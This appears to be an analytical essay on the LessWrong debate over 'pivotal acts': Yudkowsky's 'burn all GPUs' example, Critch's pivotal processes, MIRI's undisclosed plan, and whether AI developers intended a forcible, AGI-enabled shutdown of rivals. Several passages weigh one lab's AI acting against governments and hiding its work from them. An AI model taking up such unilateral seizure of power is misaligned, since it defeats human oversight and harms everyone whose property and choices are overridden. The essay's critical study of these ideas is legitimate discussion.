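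Critch preferred a pivotal process to a pivotal act. In his example, several states and companies would share the work, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territory. He admitted that the example needed many more details and that coordinating so many parties would be very difficult. He asked readers to assume that the system would be enough to make the world safe, because he was writing about how such a system might come about.

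Yudkowsky asked for the missing details. Did "way more secure" mean that superhuman AGIs had rewritten the world's software so that nobody could hack it, even through physical flaws in memory chips? How would the "world global dictatorship" that ran the emitters monitor every computer? What violence would it use on countries that refused? Would AI drones kill the political leaders who resisted, so as to spare civilians, and who would control the drones? He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary", whereas it is easy to make a plan sound harmless by leaving it vague.

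Yudkowsky referred Critch to George Orwell's 1946 essay *Politics and the English Language*. Orwell complained that political writers choose vague phrases so that nobody will picture what they are defending, as when they call the bombing of defenceless villages "pacification". Yudkowsky argued that nobody could tell whether Critch had a less frightening proposal until Critch was more specific.

It was fair of Yudkowsky to ask for details, but he supplied some himself and chose the worst available. Critch had said nothing about a dictatorship, and the states and companies in his version act separately. A group of countries could put emitters on their own soil under their own laws without killing anybody. Critch's description doesn't address countries that refuse, however. If one careless builder is enough to cause a catastrophe, a network limited to willing countries won't prevent it, and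 extending the network to the others would require some kind of force.

Another commenter on the essay, who knew a good deal about computer hardware, ended up supporting both sides. They first disputed the technical part of Yudkowsky's challenge. Rowhammer, the attack he had named, corrupts data by flipping bits in a computer's memory chips. It works only if the attacker knows exactly which hardware and software the target uses and can run a program on it without interruption for anywhere from minutes to days. Engineers can already build specialised systems, such as those for satellites, that are effectively impossible to hack, without the help of superhuman AI.

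Someone then asked whether a system that watched the world for rogue AI could be that secure, since it would have to take in huge amounts of data and be updated constantly. The commenter couldn't say, because they had no idea what the system would do. Critch hadn't explained what counts as a rogue AI, or how the system would tell one from a human hacker or a government agency, and Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint.

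The same commenter said that, as far as they knew, non-nuclear pulse weapons still relied on chemical warheads, so "pulse emitters" might in practice mean missiles. Described that way, the proposal had "a different tone to it". A false alarm would launch a missile. If the system were in the United States and the suspected AI were in China or Russia, would it fire across the border? Yudkowsky had recommended this exercise, and it worked here, because the word "missiles" made a defensive-sounding network look like a cause of war. But the commenter also thought that both Critch's emitters and the melting of GPUs were just talk.

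### How frank was the slogan?

That comparison is partly fair. "Burn all GPUs" is a vivid description of what happens to the chips, but it leaves out almost everything else Yudkowsky had demanded from Critch. It doesn't specify who gives the order, how the operators deal with the armies that come for them, or who controls the machines afterwards. Yudkowsky knew the answers were alarming. He had said elsewhere that such machines could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to, but very few people who heard the slogan would have known that.

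Even an attentive reader, the person who had asked about government backing, had taken the example for an engineering problem and missed much of what was frightening about it. Yudkowsky explained that even after solving alignment, the leaders would face a political problem he did not know how to solve, because nobody in charge of a government would understand why they had to act. The questioner thanked him and said they hadn't previously thought his version of a pivotal act "had a significant sociopolitical component". They suggested that he mention it more often, for instance on Arbital, and worried that somebody might solve alignment only to find that nobody had worked on the politics.

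Still, the example was franker than the usual alternatives. Groups that want to "ensure a safe transition" or "secure the internet" give their listeners nothing to object to, whereas everyone understands that melting the world's chips means destroying other people's property. But by the test Yudkowsky applied to Critch, he should also have said what the operators would do when a government said no.

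### Frankness and denial together

The two explanations are compatible. Someone can believe that any sufficient act would be extreme and still not intend to carry out the one he names. Yudkowsky made both points in a single paragraph of his message to Ngo. He used the example of melting GPUs to convey how far outside the Overton window a sufficient act would be, which already includes the idea of frankness, and he said he didn't plan to do it. So he didn't make up the frankness explanation in June 2022 just to answer Critch.

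The frankness and the denial undermine each other. The frankness is wasted on a listener who is reassured by the denial, and the denial does little to reassure a listener who has understood from the example that the undisclosed act is probably just as drastic. Someone who takes in both can accurately conclude that the speaker rejects this act for technical reasons and expects to need another that most people would also find unacceptable. That conclusion isn't reassuring, and Yudkowsky's prepared answer of 2021 would not have conveyed it.

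Yudkowsky's explanations also suited different audiences. He aimed the denial at imagined strangers who might be outraged, but was frank with Critch, who already believed that AGI could cause extinction and who, in Yudkowsky's view, was making a drastic intervention sound mild. Stressing different things to different people is reasonable, but both audiences could see the public posts that used the GPU example. Once Yudkowsky had published his reason for the denial, anyone who read it would know that he had picked the example partly because he could disown it.

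Both explanations rest on his claim that every sufficient act is outside the Overton window, which the argument over the immune system did not establish. Another commenter who tried to untangle the dispute noticed two possible readings. Under one, nobody could yet name a strategy that would save the world without some politically unthinkable element, and under the other, every practical strategy must contain one. Yudkowsky's questions show only that Critch's sketch had not avoided the problem.

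In the same comments, a defender of pivotal acts, apparently Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, suggested a variant of Arbital's uploads. Thousands of fast-running copies of the best thinkers could track AGI projects around the world and step in locally before anything dangerous happened, "in a more surgical way" than mass destruction of property. This sounds less frightening than melting the GPUs, but Yudkowsky's questions still apply, since somebody has to choose the thinkers, decide which laboratories they may interfere with, and deal with a government that objects. It may still be the better illustration, because it needs far less violence even allowing for those problems.

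### Candour or palatability?

Bensinger, if the comments are his, also made the fullest case for speaking plainly. He thought humanity was so far from taking AGI seriously that its current course had a negligible chance of ending well, and that small improvements in how people thought about the subject would not be enough. He preferred to talk candidly and realistically, as if the world already took the matter seriously, in the hope that the seriousness would be "infectious".

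Bensinger complained that the Overton window distorted everyone's statements in the same direction. People who worried about AGI made themselves sound more normal, treated AGI like any other business, and talked as though the future would resemble the past. If some speakers exaggerated and others played things down, an outsider could listen to all of them and get close to the truth, but when everyone tones things down, the outsider hears agreement on a milder view than the speakers hold. He added that listeners notice the lack of candour, which makes it harder for people to persuade each other.

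Critch hoped to discourage people from planning pivotal acts. Bensinger welcomed Critch's idea of a pivotal process but objected to stigmatising pivotal acts, because humanity might turn out to need one and would then face the decision unprepared. He wanted researchers to compare scenarios, assign probabilities and work out fallback plans in the open. He suspected that most people who believed in pivotal acts were unwilling to discuss them because they feared how others would react. He argued that if the best idea sounded terrible as a soundbite, people should have longer conversations about it.

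The commenter who argued with Bensinger at greatest length doubted his account of the stigma. The commenter thought that most people outside LessWrong didn't think in terms of pivotal acts at all, though they would probably be suspicious of many of them if they paid attention. On LessWrong, by contrast, the commenter saw pressure in favour of pivotal acts, because many people there believed in sudden, decisive acts and regarded gentler ways of steering events as unworkable or too optimistic. The commenter wanted to hear more there about "boring" solutions on which the world could roughly agree. If this was accurate, it took little courage to mention melting GPUs on LessWrong, and candour in Bensinger's sense would have meant saying such things to people outside.

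Bensinger's argument supports the frankness explanation but is hard to reconcile with the deniability one. He wanted people to blurt out "their actual views" and accept the consequences. Yudkowsky used the GPU example to avoid stating his actual view about which act was best. He may have had good reasons to keep that act to himself, but choosing an example so that he could disown it was still a concession to the Overton window. "Burn all GPUs" is also a soundbite that sounds worse than his considered position.

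He came closer to following Bensinger's advice in 2023, when he called in *Time* magazine for an international ban on large training runs and did not disown the proposal. He wrote that countries should put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs. When critics accused him of calling for violence, he defended the passage on Twitter. He argued that if the United States, Britain and China came to believe that a large training run might kill everyone, they should make it very clear well in advance how they would act, because a lack of clarity about such things had started both world wars.

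The article reached people whom the GPU example had not. A comment on *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* mentions that Yudkowsky's name had come up at White House press briefings. Commenters there also argued at length over why so many readers had misunderstood the passage on nuclear risk. One blamed the limits of memory, arguing that many people who are told that one thing would imply another lose track of the connection and come away believing that the speaker asserted both. On this account, readers needed to already know how deterrence works, and those who didn't replaced Yudkowsky's sentence with a simpler and crazier one.

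A second commenter thought that readers can follow an implication when they care about it, but refuse to reason about a situation they consider impossible. That would also explain some of the indignation over the GPUs. A reader who is sure that AGI will not kill everyone sees no reason to consider what it would take to prevent this, and so reacts only to the proposal to destroy the GPUs.

Another commenter thought Yudkowsky could have avoided much of the trouble. In this commenter's view, "run some risk" could mean many things, and most smart people who spent five minutes looking for the sentences most likely to do damage would have found the ones about nuclear war. The commenter wanted people to work out difficult ideas where others would follow them carefully, and to publish simpler versions elsewhere. When an audience isn't following carefully, it is unwise to say something only a few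 words away from a crazy claim. The GPU example has this weakness, because anyone who repeats it without the denial makes it sound as if Yudkowsky proposed burning all the GPUs.

Another participant, however, suspected that the hostile reactions to the article had little to do with conversational norms and came from disagreement about how far anyone should go to slow down AI. People who don't think doom is certain will object to extreme measures however clearly someone describes them. This participant then summed up Yudkowsky's position as the view that airstrikes leading to global nuclear war are "okay if AI is slowed down". Yudkowsky had written of running some risk of such a war, but he had also ranked preventing extinction from AI above preventing nuclear war, which made the harsher summary easy to write.

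## Was a real plan being withheld?

In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky wrote that "the actual thing I have in mind is more alignable" than melting the GPUs, but he did not say what it was. He left this out himself, since MIRI removed some people's names before publishing the conversation but cut nothing of substance. Four years later, a critic who had apparently learned what the act was still didn't know whether he was free to discuss it.

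### Clues to the undisclosed act

Yudkowsky's other remarks narrow down the act he had in mind a little. It needed an AGI, since he knew of nothing decisive that humans could do alone. It was as far outside the Overton window as the GPU example, but fewer details had to go right. Seven minutes after mentioning it, he told Ngo that if humanity survived at all, he hoped it would do so by using a superintelligence only for "engineering nanosystems". He expected the first usable alignment solution to be 98% a matter of keeping the system from thinking about dangerous topics it didn't need. Nine months later, in *AGI Ruin*, he still wrote of a "pivotal superhuman engineering task". He may therefore have meant some contained piece of nanotechnology that would do something most people would find outrageous, though nothing he wrote confirms this.

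An act that is easier to align is not necessarily less violent. Some time after *AGI Ruin*, a member of MIRI's staff advised groups at the frontier of AI to pick the easiest act to align among those that would end the danger. To explain what "easiest" meant, the staff member quoted a principle from Arbital that the least dangerous plan is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AGI, even if another plan involves fewer risky-looking physical actions. An act could be easier to align in this sense than melting the GPUs and still destroy more.

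In a comment thread from November 2021, Yudkowsky again alluded to an unnamed act, "the least difficult pivotal act I can currently see". The person who had asked him about government backing asked whether he had a plan for telling the people who would benefit from knowing about it, and whether he would write about it "in some deniable way" or they should ask him privately. The person also asked whether this act had political problems like those of melting the GPUs.

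Yudkowsky does not appear to have answered. The next reply was about Singapore, which would be harder to threaten if it had an ally able to find and melt arbitrary objects. He had partly answered the last question just before it was asked, when he said he couldn't see any government or owner of a big AI laboratory knowingly going along with any pivotal act, but the questions about communication stayed open.

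### Indignation or infohazard?

Yudkowsky's only stated motive was to be able to tell indignant people that he didn't plan to do what he had described. This requires some secrecy, because he would have to defend the real act once he named it. But it explains only why he kept the act from people who might be indignant, not why he would keep it from colleagues who already accepted that something drastic was necessary.

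Others suggested that the act was an infohazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. One commenter, who doubted that any workable pivotal act existed, conceded that MIRI might have a plan but be withholding the details "due to infohazard concerns". This is plausible, since a government that knew of the act could seize the project before it was ready, and a less careful group might try the act itself. But Yudkowsky does not appear to have given this reason.

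The closest thing to inside testimony comes from Wei Dai, who had argued since 2004 against MIRI's plans to build a world-altering AI. In a comment on his own post, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025), he wrote that burning all the GPUs was "not Eliezer's actual task". He said he couldn't remember Yudkowsky's reason for keeping the actual task secret, so he didn't know whether he could talk about it. He thought the actual task had "similar problems".

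Dai could hardly have compared the two tasks without knowing what the secret one was, so Yudkowsky had not kept it from everyone. Dai's comment also implies that Yudkowsky had once given a reason for the secrecy, which Dai had since forgotten. The reason might have been an infohazard, or the same wish to avoid indignation that Yudkowsky had already described in public.

### MIRI's confidential research

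People who suspect a hidden plan can point to MIRI's policy, adopted in 2018, of not publishing its research by default. Habryka, commenting on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, remembered a period of four or five years in which research at MIRI was "confidential-by-default". Such a policy makes sense if you worry about infohazards, since a result that helps people align a powerful AI may also help them build one.

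The policy was about research, and MIRI kept discussing strategy in public. By Habryka's count, the policy was probably still in force when MIRI released the conversation with Ngo, in which Yudkowsky explained at length why somebody would have to carry out a pivotal act. The policy is therefore poor evidence that MIRI had a rule against naming such an act, though Yudkowsky could have kept the act to himself without a rule.

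Even so, confidential research made MIRI's strategy harder to understand. Habryka had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and he believed their plan was to make technical progress, build up a research field and improve the judgement of key decision-makers. But he said he understood the confidential years much less well, and he found it plausible that MIRI had then put more of its effort into building an aligned AI itself. Another participant, posting as jessicata, had taken part in offline discussions at MIRI and said the confidentiality made it harder to judge how much leverage the organisation thought it had.

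The discussions jessicata remembered mostly resemble what Arbital had published on the open internet. People talked about melting all the GPUs, and about using AI for uploading or nanotechnology. Jessicata suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, and was told the act had to be much bigger. Someone also raised "weak nanotech", but MIRI's people didn't accept that it would be enough. Jessicata's account contains no sign that MIRI had a second, secret list.

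### What had already been made public

The best-developed alternative to melting the GPUs was whole-brain emulation, or uploading. A June 2022 proposal, apparently Bensinger's, was that uploaded thinkers should police the world's AGI projects. Arbital had already listed uploading.

Because the idea was public, other people could criticize it. In a separate thread, one commenter had heard somebody from MIRI argue that uploading was unworkable, but wasn't sure why. Another gave what they called the standard counterargument, that a computer able to run a human mind can run an AI at least as capable, so AI will have passed human level and run out of control before uploading is possible.

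A third commenter answered that a limited AI could design a nanofactory, which could make computers fast enough for the emulations. On this view, the harder problem would be getting a limited AI to do neuroscience well. To get around that, somebody else suggested having the AI build a general system for scanning living tissue, which its operators would test on more and more complex animals. They would then use the system, not the AI, to scan people. This commenter suspected that the plan would come too late, because the hardware would already have made dangerous AI possible.

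Uploading fits some of the clues about the act Yudkowsky had in mind, since it would need advanced engineering and the operators could do most of the work in a closed laboratory. But he had little reason to hide something that Arbital described openly. Uploading also isn't obviously as far outside the Overton window as destroying the world's chips, unless the uploads go on to interfere with other people's projects. One commenter under Dai's post recalled that MIRI switched around 2016 to the idea of a limited science-and-engineering AI that would stabilise the world, after which a team of "probably-uploads" would solve the rest of the problem. In that account, the stabilising act came before the uploads, and the commenter didn't name it.

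In 2023 Yudkowsky did state a preference. When an interviewer asked what the plan was if humanity waited a few years, he said that alignment would not be solved in that time and that he hoped for something like enhancing human intelligence. He doubted there would be time for genetically engineered people to grow up, "but maybe". He thought that making people smarter, unlike making an extremely smart AI, had a chance of going right. His article calling for a ban on large training runs had mentioned a possible exception for AIs trained solely on problems in biology. They would not learn from internet text or reach the level of talking and planning, and he would drop the exception at once if it complicated the ban.

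This did not reveal the act Yudkowsky had kept secret in 2021. That act required an aligned AGI, and by 2023 he was looking for a route that didn't. His interest in human enhancement wasn't new either. Habryka quoted an early paper in which Yudkowsky said he had no strong confidence that building a friendly AI was easier or safer than augmenting humans, and that he might "switch jobs" if a good enough technique turned up.

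Habryka also described MIRI as currently working on a pivotal act, an international AI ban perhaps followed by a programme of intelligence enhancement. jessicata objected that in the earlier period MIRI had clearly thought a pivotal act required AGI. That requirement would exclude the ban as well.

| Act named in public | Who favoured it | Could it be the undisclosed act of 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading the best thinkers | Apparently Bensinger, 2022 | Possibly, but Arbital had already published the idea |
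| Enhancing human intelligence | Yudkowsky, 2023 | Unlikely, because he wanted it as an alternative to using AGI |
| An international ban on dangerous AI | Yudkowsky, 2023; MIRI later | No, because people could do it without an AGI |

In 2021, the general strategy and several candidate acts were public, but the act Yudkowsky preferred was not. It was apparently still secret in 2025, when Dai hesitated to name it. By then the secrecy mattered much less, because Yudkowsky no longer expected anyone to have an AGI that could safely carry out the act.

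### A plan, or a belief in one?

The commenter who brought up infohazards also argued that if the approach was workable, some pivotal act should look as though it might succeed in reality. The commenter had never heard of one and was struggling to think of one. MIRI might have such an act and be keeping it secret, but the commenter wrote that an outside observer had to give some probability to "that being self-delusion".

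Yudkowsky could be wrong about his plan without lying. Someone who sincerely believes in a plan will talk about it the same way whether it is good or has a serious flaw that other people would find. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an outsider gives a 20% chance that his undisclosed act would work and an 80% chance that it has a flaw he hasn't noticed. He would say that he had something more alignable in mind in both cases, so his saying it should leave the outsider's estimate at 20%.

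Dai's comment is better evidence because it comes from someone other than Yudkowsky. Dai thought Yudkowsky was clearly overconfident, and Dai had no interest in making MIRI look well prepared. If he says there was an actual task, there very probably was one, so we can dismiss the suspicion that Yudkowsky had nothing in mind. But the comment also makes self-delusion more likely, because Dai, the only outsider known to have considered the act, didn't think much of it.

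Readers can't check Dai's verdict on the undisclosed act because they can't see what he was judging. He had just objected that if the GPUs were burned, everyone would build new ones and the race would restart the day after. Yudkowsky had answered that objection in 2021 by specifying machines that also stop anyone from building new clusters. Dai may have been thinking of machines that only burn GPUs, and he may have underrated the undisclosed act in the same way. Or the act may really fail because the race would restart.

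Yudkowsky's defenders can fairly reply that his argument about power doesn't depend on a secret plan. Anyone can assess the reasoning in item 7 of *AGI Ruin* without knowing which pivotal act he favours. Critch did so in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He quoted the passage, said he believed it was correct and called it an important realisation. He then used it against pivotal acts, arguing that if one actor can't bring about the outcome safely, nobody should encourage a single actor to try.

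But the reply defends only the pessimistic half of Yudkowsky's position. He also said that an easier act than melting the GPUs existed, so the GPU example slightly overestimated the power needed. Those claims depend on the undisclosed act, or some other easier act, being sufficient. If he was deluded about it, the argument about power would stand, and humanity would have one fewer way out than he thought. A sceptic who shows that there was no good plan therefore removes a reason for thinking that a group which solved alignment would know what to do next, but does not show that AGI is less dangerous.

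### The costs of secrecy

Outsiders could not check the undisclosed act, the one Yudkowsky took seriously, for mistakes. Once the GPU example was public, commenters found several gaps in it, and Yudkowsky specified a version that lasted. Judging from Dai's comment, at least one capable critic examined the undisclosed act and wasn't convinced, but held back his criticism because he couldn't remember the terms on which he knew about it. Telling people privately doesn't help much if they can't publish their objections.

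Dai objected more broadly to small teams working quickly and in secret. He compared them with cryptographers, who publish their security proofs to a research community that has every incentive to find flaws. Some widely used systems have still turned out to be insecure years later because a proof rested on a wrong assumption, such as one about what an attacker could do. Cryptography is also a simpler problem than aligning an AGI, and people have studied it for decades. A closed team that had "triple quadruple checked everything", as another commenter put it, would deserve much less trust. Dai concluded that such a team could never be justifiably confident enough to launch, so a cautious team would never carry out its plan and only a reckless one would.

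The other commenter thought this went too far. People do build systems that are probably quite secure, and overconfidence among many amateurs doesn't prove that an expert can't know when a system is sound. If a group had a real, thoroughly checked solution and a decent governance process, the commenter would have wanted it to go ahead, even with something like burning all the GPUs. Dai asked what that process would be and whether anyone had written it down. He found it implausible that a project aiming for speed and secrecy could have such a process.

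Habryka also quoted an older defence of small teams by Carl Shulman, who had argued that one purpose of a small team was that it could "actually stop and abandon" a design it couldn't show to be safe. Habryka thought MIRI had confirmed this when it did its confidential research, realised that it wasn't going to work and changed direction. That gives Shulman's argument some support, but MIRI's staff said they had given up on those research directions because progress was too slow, which a team can notice without outside help. Dai was instead worried that a team might miss a flaw in a plan that seemed to be going well.

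Secrecy also hindered political preparation. Yudkowsky had said that even with alignment solved, he didn't know how to get a government to accept a pivotal act. Lawyers and diplomats can't do much to prepare for an act nobody has described to them. They would need to know whether it destroys property, whether it crosses borders, and whether it takes a day or must be enforced for decades.

Secrecy only partly explains why so little of this work took place. In *the thing where it keeps being literally him doing this stuff*, a writer complained that effective altruists and rationalists had avoided the whole subject of pivotal acts for years. Most of them would have agreed that if many groups deployed AGI, at least one would destroy the world, but they didn't draw the obvious conclusion that one of the first groups would need a fast way to stop AGI from spreading. Naming another pivotal act might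 not have changed that. Still, people who did want to work on the politics had only the disowned example to work from.

Yudkowsky could have helped them without revealing the act or its engineering, by saying how much force it involved, whose consent it needed and how long it had to last. The commenter of November 2021 had requested roughly this information by asking whether the act's political problems were like those of melting the GPUs.

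## Did the examples reveal real intentions?

Someone who talks about melting the world's GPUs may mean any of four things, listed below from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

| Level | What the speaker means |
|---|---|
| Illustration | Preventing the catastrophe would take about this much power |
| Necessity | Unless somebody carries out an act of about this size, everyone will probably die |
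| Preparation | A particular group, such as an AI company, should get ready to carry one out |
| Endorsement | Somebody should carry out this very act |

A speaker can hold one of these views without holding the next. A doctor may think that only an operation will save a patient and still not trust any available surgeon to attempt it.

Most of Yudkowsky's statements about GPUs are easy to classify. When he told Ngo in September 2021 that the example showed roughly how much power was needed, he was using it as an illustration. In *AGI Ruin* he made a claim about what was necessary, arguing that somebody had to stop the other builders and that no weak AI could do it. In his disavowals he denied endorsing the act, at least for as long as he thought an easier one would be enough. It is harder to establish whether he wanted a real company or team to prepare for some other act, because his disavowals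 don't cover that.

### The people Critch met

The best evidence that anyone wanted this comes from Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, posted in April 2022. He reported hearing the same argument from dozens of people. They worried that someone careless would build AGI next, and concluded that the first group to have a safe AGI should use it to build weapons against everyone else's hardware, such as nanotechnology that targets GPUs or drones carrying small electromagnetic charges.

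When Critch pressed them, at least a dozen of the people he met stood by the idea that an AGI laboratory should shut down the others by force. In his paraphrase, they said this was the only morally right thing for it to do, and that force was necessary because otherwise nobody would shut the others down.

At effective altruist and rationalist events, Critch had often heard people say that an AI laboratory, which he didn't name, should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI. When he questioned them, they said that of course they didn't mean it. He presumed that some had exaggerated to make the conversation more fun. They may have been telling the truth when they denied meaning it, or that may just have been the easiest way to end an argument with someone who disapproved.

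The dozen sincere advocates belong in the preparation category, and some may have endorsed something very close to the GPU example. But Critch used "forcibly" broadly, to include hacking into competitors to destroy their data, using tiny robots to wreck hardware without directly hurting anyone, running automated media campaigns to get a company closed by legal means, and making threats. Someone could agree that one laboratory should forcibly shut down the rest without having melting GPUs in mind.

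All of this rests on Critch's recollection alone. He named nobody and hadn't sampled people systematically. He also didn't say how many people he had discussed AI with, so a dozen advocates could be 12% of a hundred acquaintances or 1.2% of a thousand. Because he was arguing against the view, he may have remembered the most alarming answers best. In his favour, he had worked at MIRI and knew these circles well. He also included points that made the problem look smaller, writing that he didn't think most effective altruists or rationalists accepted the argument and that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to accept it either.

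Even if Critch remembered everything correctly, his reports are poor evidence about Yudkowsky, since he didn't attribute the argument to him. They also don't show that the advocates could act on it. One commenter supposed that the advocates had little influence over the laboratories they were urging to act, and thought this was "potentially the worst of both worlds", because such talk was harmful and of little use.

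Critch thought humanity should develop weapons that could destroy other people's computers, such as pulse emitters, and keep them for emergencies. These might include an AGI that had leaked onto the internet or "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely". He therefore agreed with the people he criticised that someone should prepare to destroy hardware, but he objected to AGI developers planning it.

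Yudkowsky answered that Critch's version sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He challenged Critch to bring it about, or to start with what should be the far simpler task of getting governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous. If Critch managed the emergency weapons, Yudkowsky would "change how I speak of pivotal acts". Critch admitted that, as a detached observer, he might bet on Yudkowsky's side, but he didn't think it productive to give up on mainstream institutions. On this evidence, Yudkowsky talked about acts by a single group because he expected governments to fail and so thought such acts were necessary.

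### An ambiguous passage

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch wrote that Yudkowsky "(seemingly)" advocated using AI for a pivotal act. Critch was unsure whether Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin*, also intended developers to plan on burning other people's GPUs.

When a writer says that one option works and makes fun of the alternative, readers will usually assume that he recommends the first. Yudkowsky writes that burning all GPUs "would actually stop" Facebook's researchers, and contrasts this with "weaksauce Overton-abiding stuff", such as setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to give scientifically literate arguments. He also addresses the reader as "you" and puts that reader in the position of a developer who can't solve the problem alone and so is "resorting to some cognitive system" that can.

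Yudkowsky's example of burning the GPUs is better read as an illustration of his claim that a strong act is necessary. He described what burning them would achieve and concluded that no pivotal weak act exists, so he only needed an example of a strong one. His disavowal supports this reading but doesn't resolve Critch's larger worry, because Yudkowsky could reject burning GPUs and still want a laboratory to plan something equally forceful.

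One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum got the impression that the examples revealed real intentions. The reader wrote of using an AGI to "(metaphorically) burn all GPUs", so they understood that the act stood for something else. But they took items 5 and 6 to mean that whoever first developed AGI must soon use it for an equally powerful act, and they worried that somebody might actually try.

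### Hassabis and Singapore

Yudkowsky came closest to naming a group in November 2021, when he answered the question about government backing. He said he saw no realistic way for anyone to get that far, then mentioned Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and an emergency pact with Singapore, though he raised the pact only as a question.

He doubted that the laboratories' owners or governments would knowingly go along with a pivotal act, but he expected them to be happy to keep making an AI more powerful until it destroyed the world, as long as it didn't look deliberate. He wrote that it was much easier to imagine Hassabis "forming a siloed team" or making the pact than to see how anyone would safely align the AI that carried out the act.

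A siloed team keeps its work from the rest of the organisation. Since Yudkowsky had just ruled out the knowing consent of owners and governments, this team would presumably have had to hide its work from Google, which owned DeepMind, and from the British government. Besides illustrating a level of power, he was considering which real person might carry out a pivotal act and how that person could get around everyone with authority over him. He also thought the political problem looked "a lot less impossible" than the technical one. Anyone who already suspected him of hoping for a secret project at DeepMind could find some support in this.

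But Yudkowsky doesn't say in the comment that Hassabis should form such a team. He was answering a question about feasibility, and he counted the politics as part of the difficulty of any pivotal act. The comparison with alignment offers little encouragement, because he thought aligning such an AI was close to hopeless, and many unlikely events are easier to imagine than that. There is also no sign that Hassabis was interested. Yudkowsky treats a pivotal act as possible in the real world, which fits a belief that one is necessary, but he doesn't ask anyone to prepare.

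### Stronger statements from others

Some commenters on these essays went further than Yudkowsky. Their comments are better evidence than Critch's anonymous conversations because anyone can check the wording.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that a group aiming to act alone was "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely to succeed than one aiming for joint action by governments, even after allowing for how others would react to the group's intentions. He also sometimes advised people to think of themselves as villains, because their idea of goodness came partly from stories in which no hero ever sacrifices one bystander to save ten. Wentworth was arguing for preparation, though he didn't say which group should prepare.

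The blogger Scott Alexander was more cautious. He agreed that it was not necessarily a good idea to found "the Let's Commit A Pivotal Act AI Company". But he thought a team that found itself able to destroy all competing projects should conclude that others were close behind and that regulation had failed, and that perhaps it should then act. He suggested spreading a norm that good people who stumble on such an opportunity should take it. This position doesn't fit neatly on the scale, because he was open to someone carrying out an act that nobody had set out to prepare for. Another commenter went further, and thought AGI organisations should take the option seriously earlier and make it more central to their strategy.

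If the comments under Critch's second essay are Bensinger's, he put "a large majority of humanity's hope" in somebody carrying out a pivotal act. If the future is saved, he thought there was only about a 2–5% chance that a pivotal process would be what saved it. He called melting the GPUs a "toy proposal" and wanted to look for acts that were less destructive and easier to align. He also feared that a project that had never considered a pivotal act would rush into one at the last minute, and would much rather people had spent decades thinking about it first, which is a mild form of preparation. His main opponent in the thread gave planned pivotal acts the same 2–5% chance of being the solution, so even regular participants in these debates disagreed completely about whether one was necessary.

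The writer who had complained that effective altruists avoided the subject urged people to imagine being in charge of the first project to develop AGI, and to work out what they would do. The writer wanted *AGI Ruin* to be the first draft of an "actual business plan for saving the world", whether for humanity or for "some specific group". This is hard to dismiss as a thought experiment. But *AGI Ruin* is mostly about why alignment is difficult, and a group that adopted it as a plan would still have had to choose a pivotal act.

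At least one commenter on *AGI Ruin* was willing to accept the GPU example itself. If somebody built a powerful AGI and the only harm to most humans was that it burned their GPUs, the commenter considered that an easy trade. Even this comment is closer to consenting to the act than to urging anyone to carry it out.

### Does believing in an act mean planning one?

Defenders of pivotal acts say that the examples did not reveal real intentions. One of them objected to Critch's phrase "pivotal act philosophy" because it sounded as if people valued such acts for their own sake. The commenter said that some people thought a pivotal act might be necessary, as many unpleasant things are, and that most would think it much less likely to be necessary if someone could stop the AI race another way.

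The same distinction came up in an argument over whether such plans amount to taking over the world. One participant said that getting enough power to defy every government, including your own, was at least close to it. Another replied that it matters a great deal whether you intend to act yourself or suggest that someone else should. Asking the United States government to use AI to stop anyone from building a more dangerous one, for example, doesn't give you significant power. This is a good defence of people who advise governments, but a weaker one of someone who imagines a siloed team hiding from the government.

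MIRI took some care to discourage readers from acting alone. When it published follow-ups to the conversation with Ngo in November 2021, Bensinger added a note telling readers to learn about the "unilateralist's curse": if any one of many people can take a risky step alone, the person who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it. He also recommended an older essay in which Yudkowsky argued that people should distrust themselves when they conclude that a good end justifies harmful means. An organisation trying to recruit volunteers for a pivotal act would have had little reason to add such a warning. But the warning doesn't rule out that a careful group intended to carry one out, believing it had allowed for its own bias.

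Nobody has documented a project to carry out a pivotal act. How much that proves depends on whether outsiders would notice the preparations. In a comment on Critch's first essay, someone who worked on hardware and software systems described what building GPU-melting nanomachines would require. The team would need custom machinery, many contractors, billions of dollars, and parts that normally took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive and sometimes took more than a year during the chip shortage at the time. The commenter expected technicians to brag in bars and competitors to notice the enormous factory. If anyone had started building the machines, outsiders would probably have found out.

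However, people who believed in pivotal acts expected an AGI to design the machines, so nobody could start building them until somebody had an AGI. Before then, a group could prepare only by doing alignment research and discussing which act to choose. People at MIRI did both, which suggests they wanted some group to be ready. If MIRI also tried to build an aligned AI itself during its confidential years, as Habryka found plausible, it may at one time have hoped to be that group. None of this shows that MIRI had settled on an act or arranged for anyone to carry one out.

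### Later evidence

By 2023, the hope that a responsible company would use its AGI to protect everyone had largely gone. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* argues that the most responsible developers might avoid destroying the world themselves but be unable to use AGI safely to stop AGI from spreading. On this view, their developing AGI first would then be no better than their shutting down, or than the least responsible developers getting it first. That removes the reason for wanting any company to prepare a pivotal act, since a careful leader was supposed to be worth having because it could carry one out.

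Bensinger, whose Effective Altruism Forum profile lists him as working at MIRI, later rejected even a government project to build superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed that the United States build it before its rivals. Bensinger compared this to expecting a huge bureaucracy to open a thirty-digit combination lock within a few years. He wanted governments to agree on a ban instead, and pointed out that they ban things all the time. If he also wrote the 2022 comments, he had gone from wanting developers to think ahead about pivotal acts to wanting governments to stop them from building superintelligence at all. Wentworth also shifted a little. About a year after his exchange with Critch, he conceded that events counted somewhat against his pessimism about governments, although he still didn't expect them to ban research into more capable AI.

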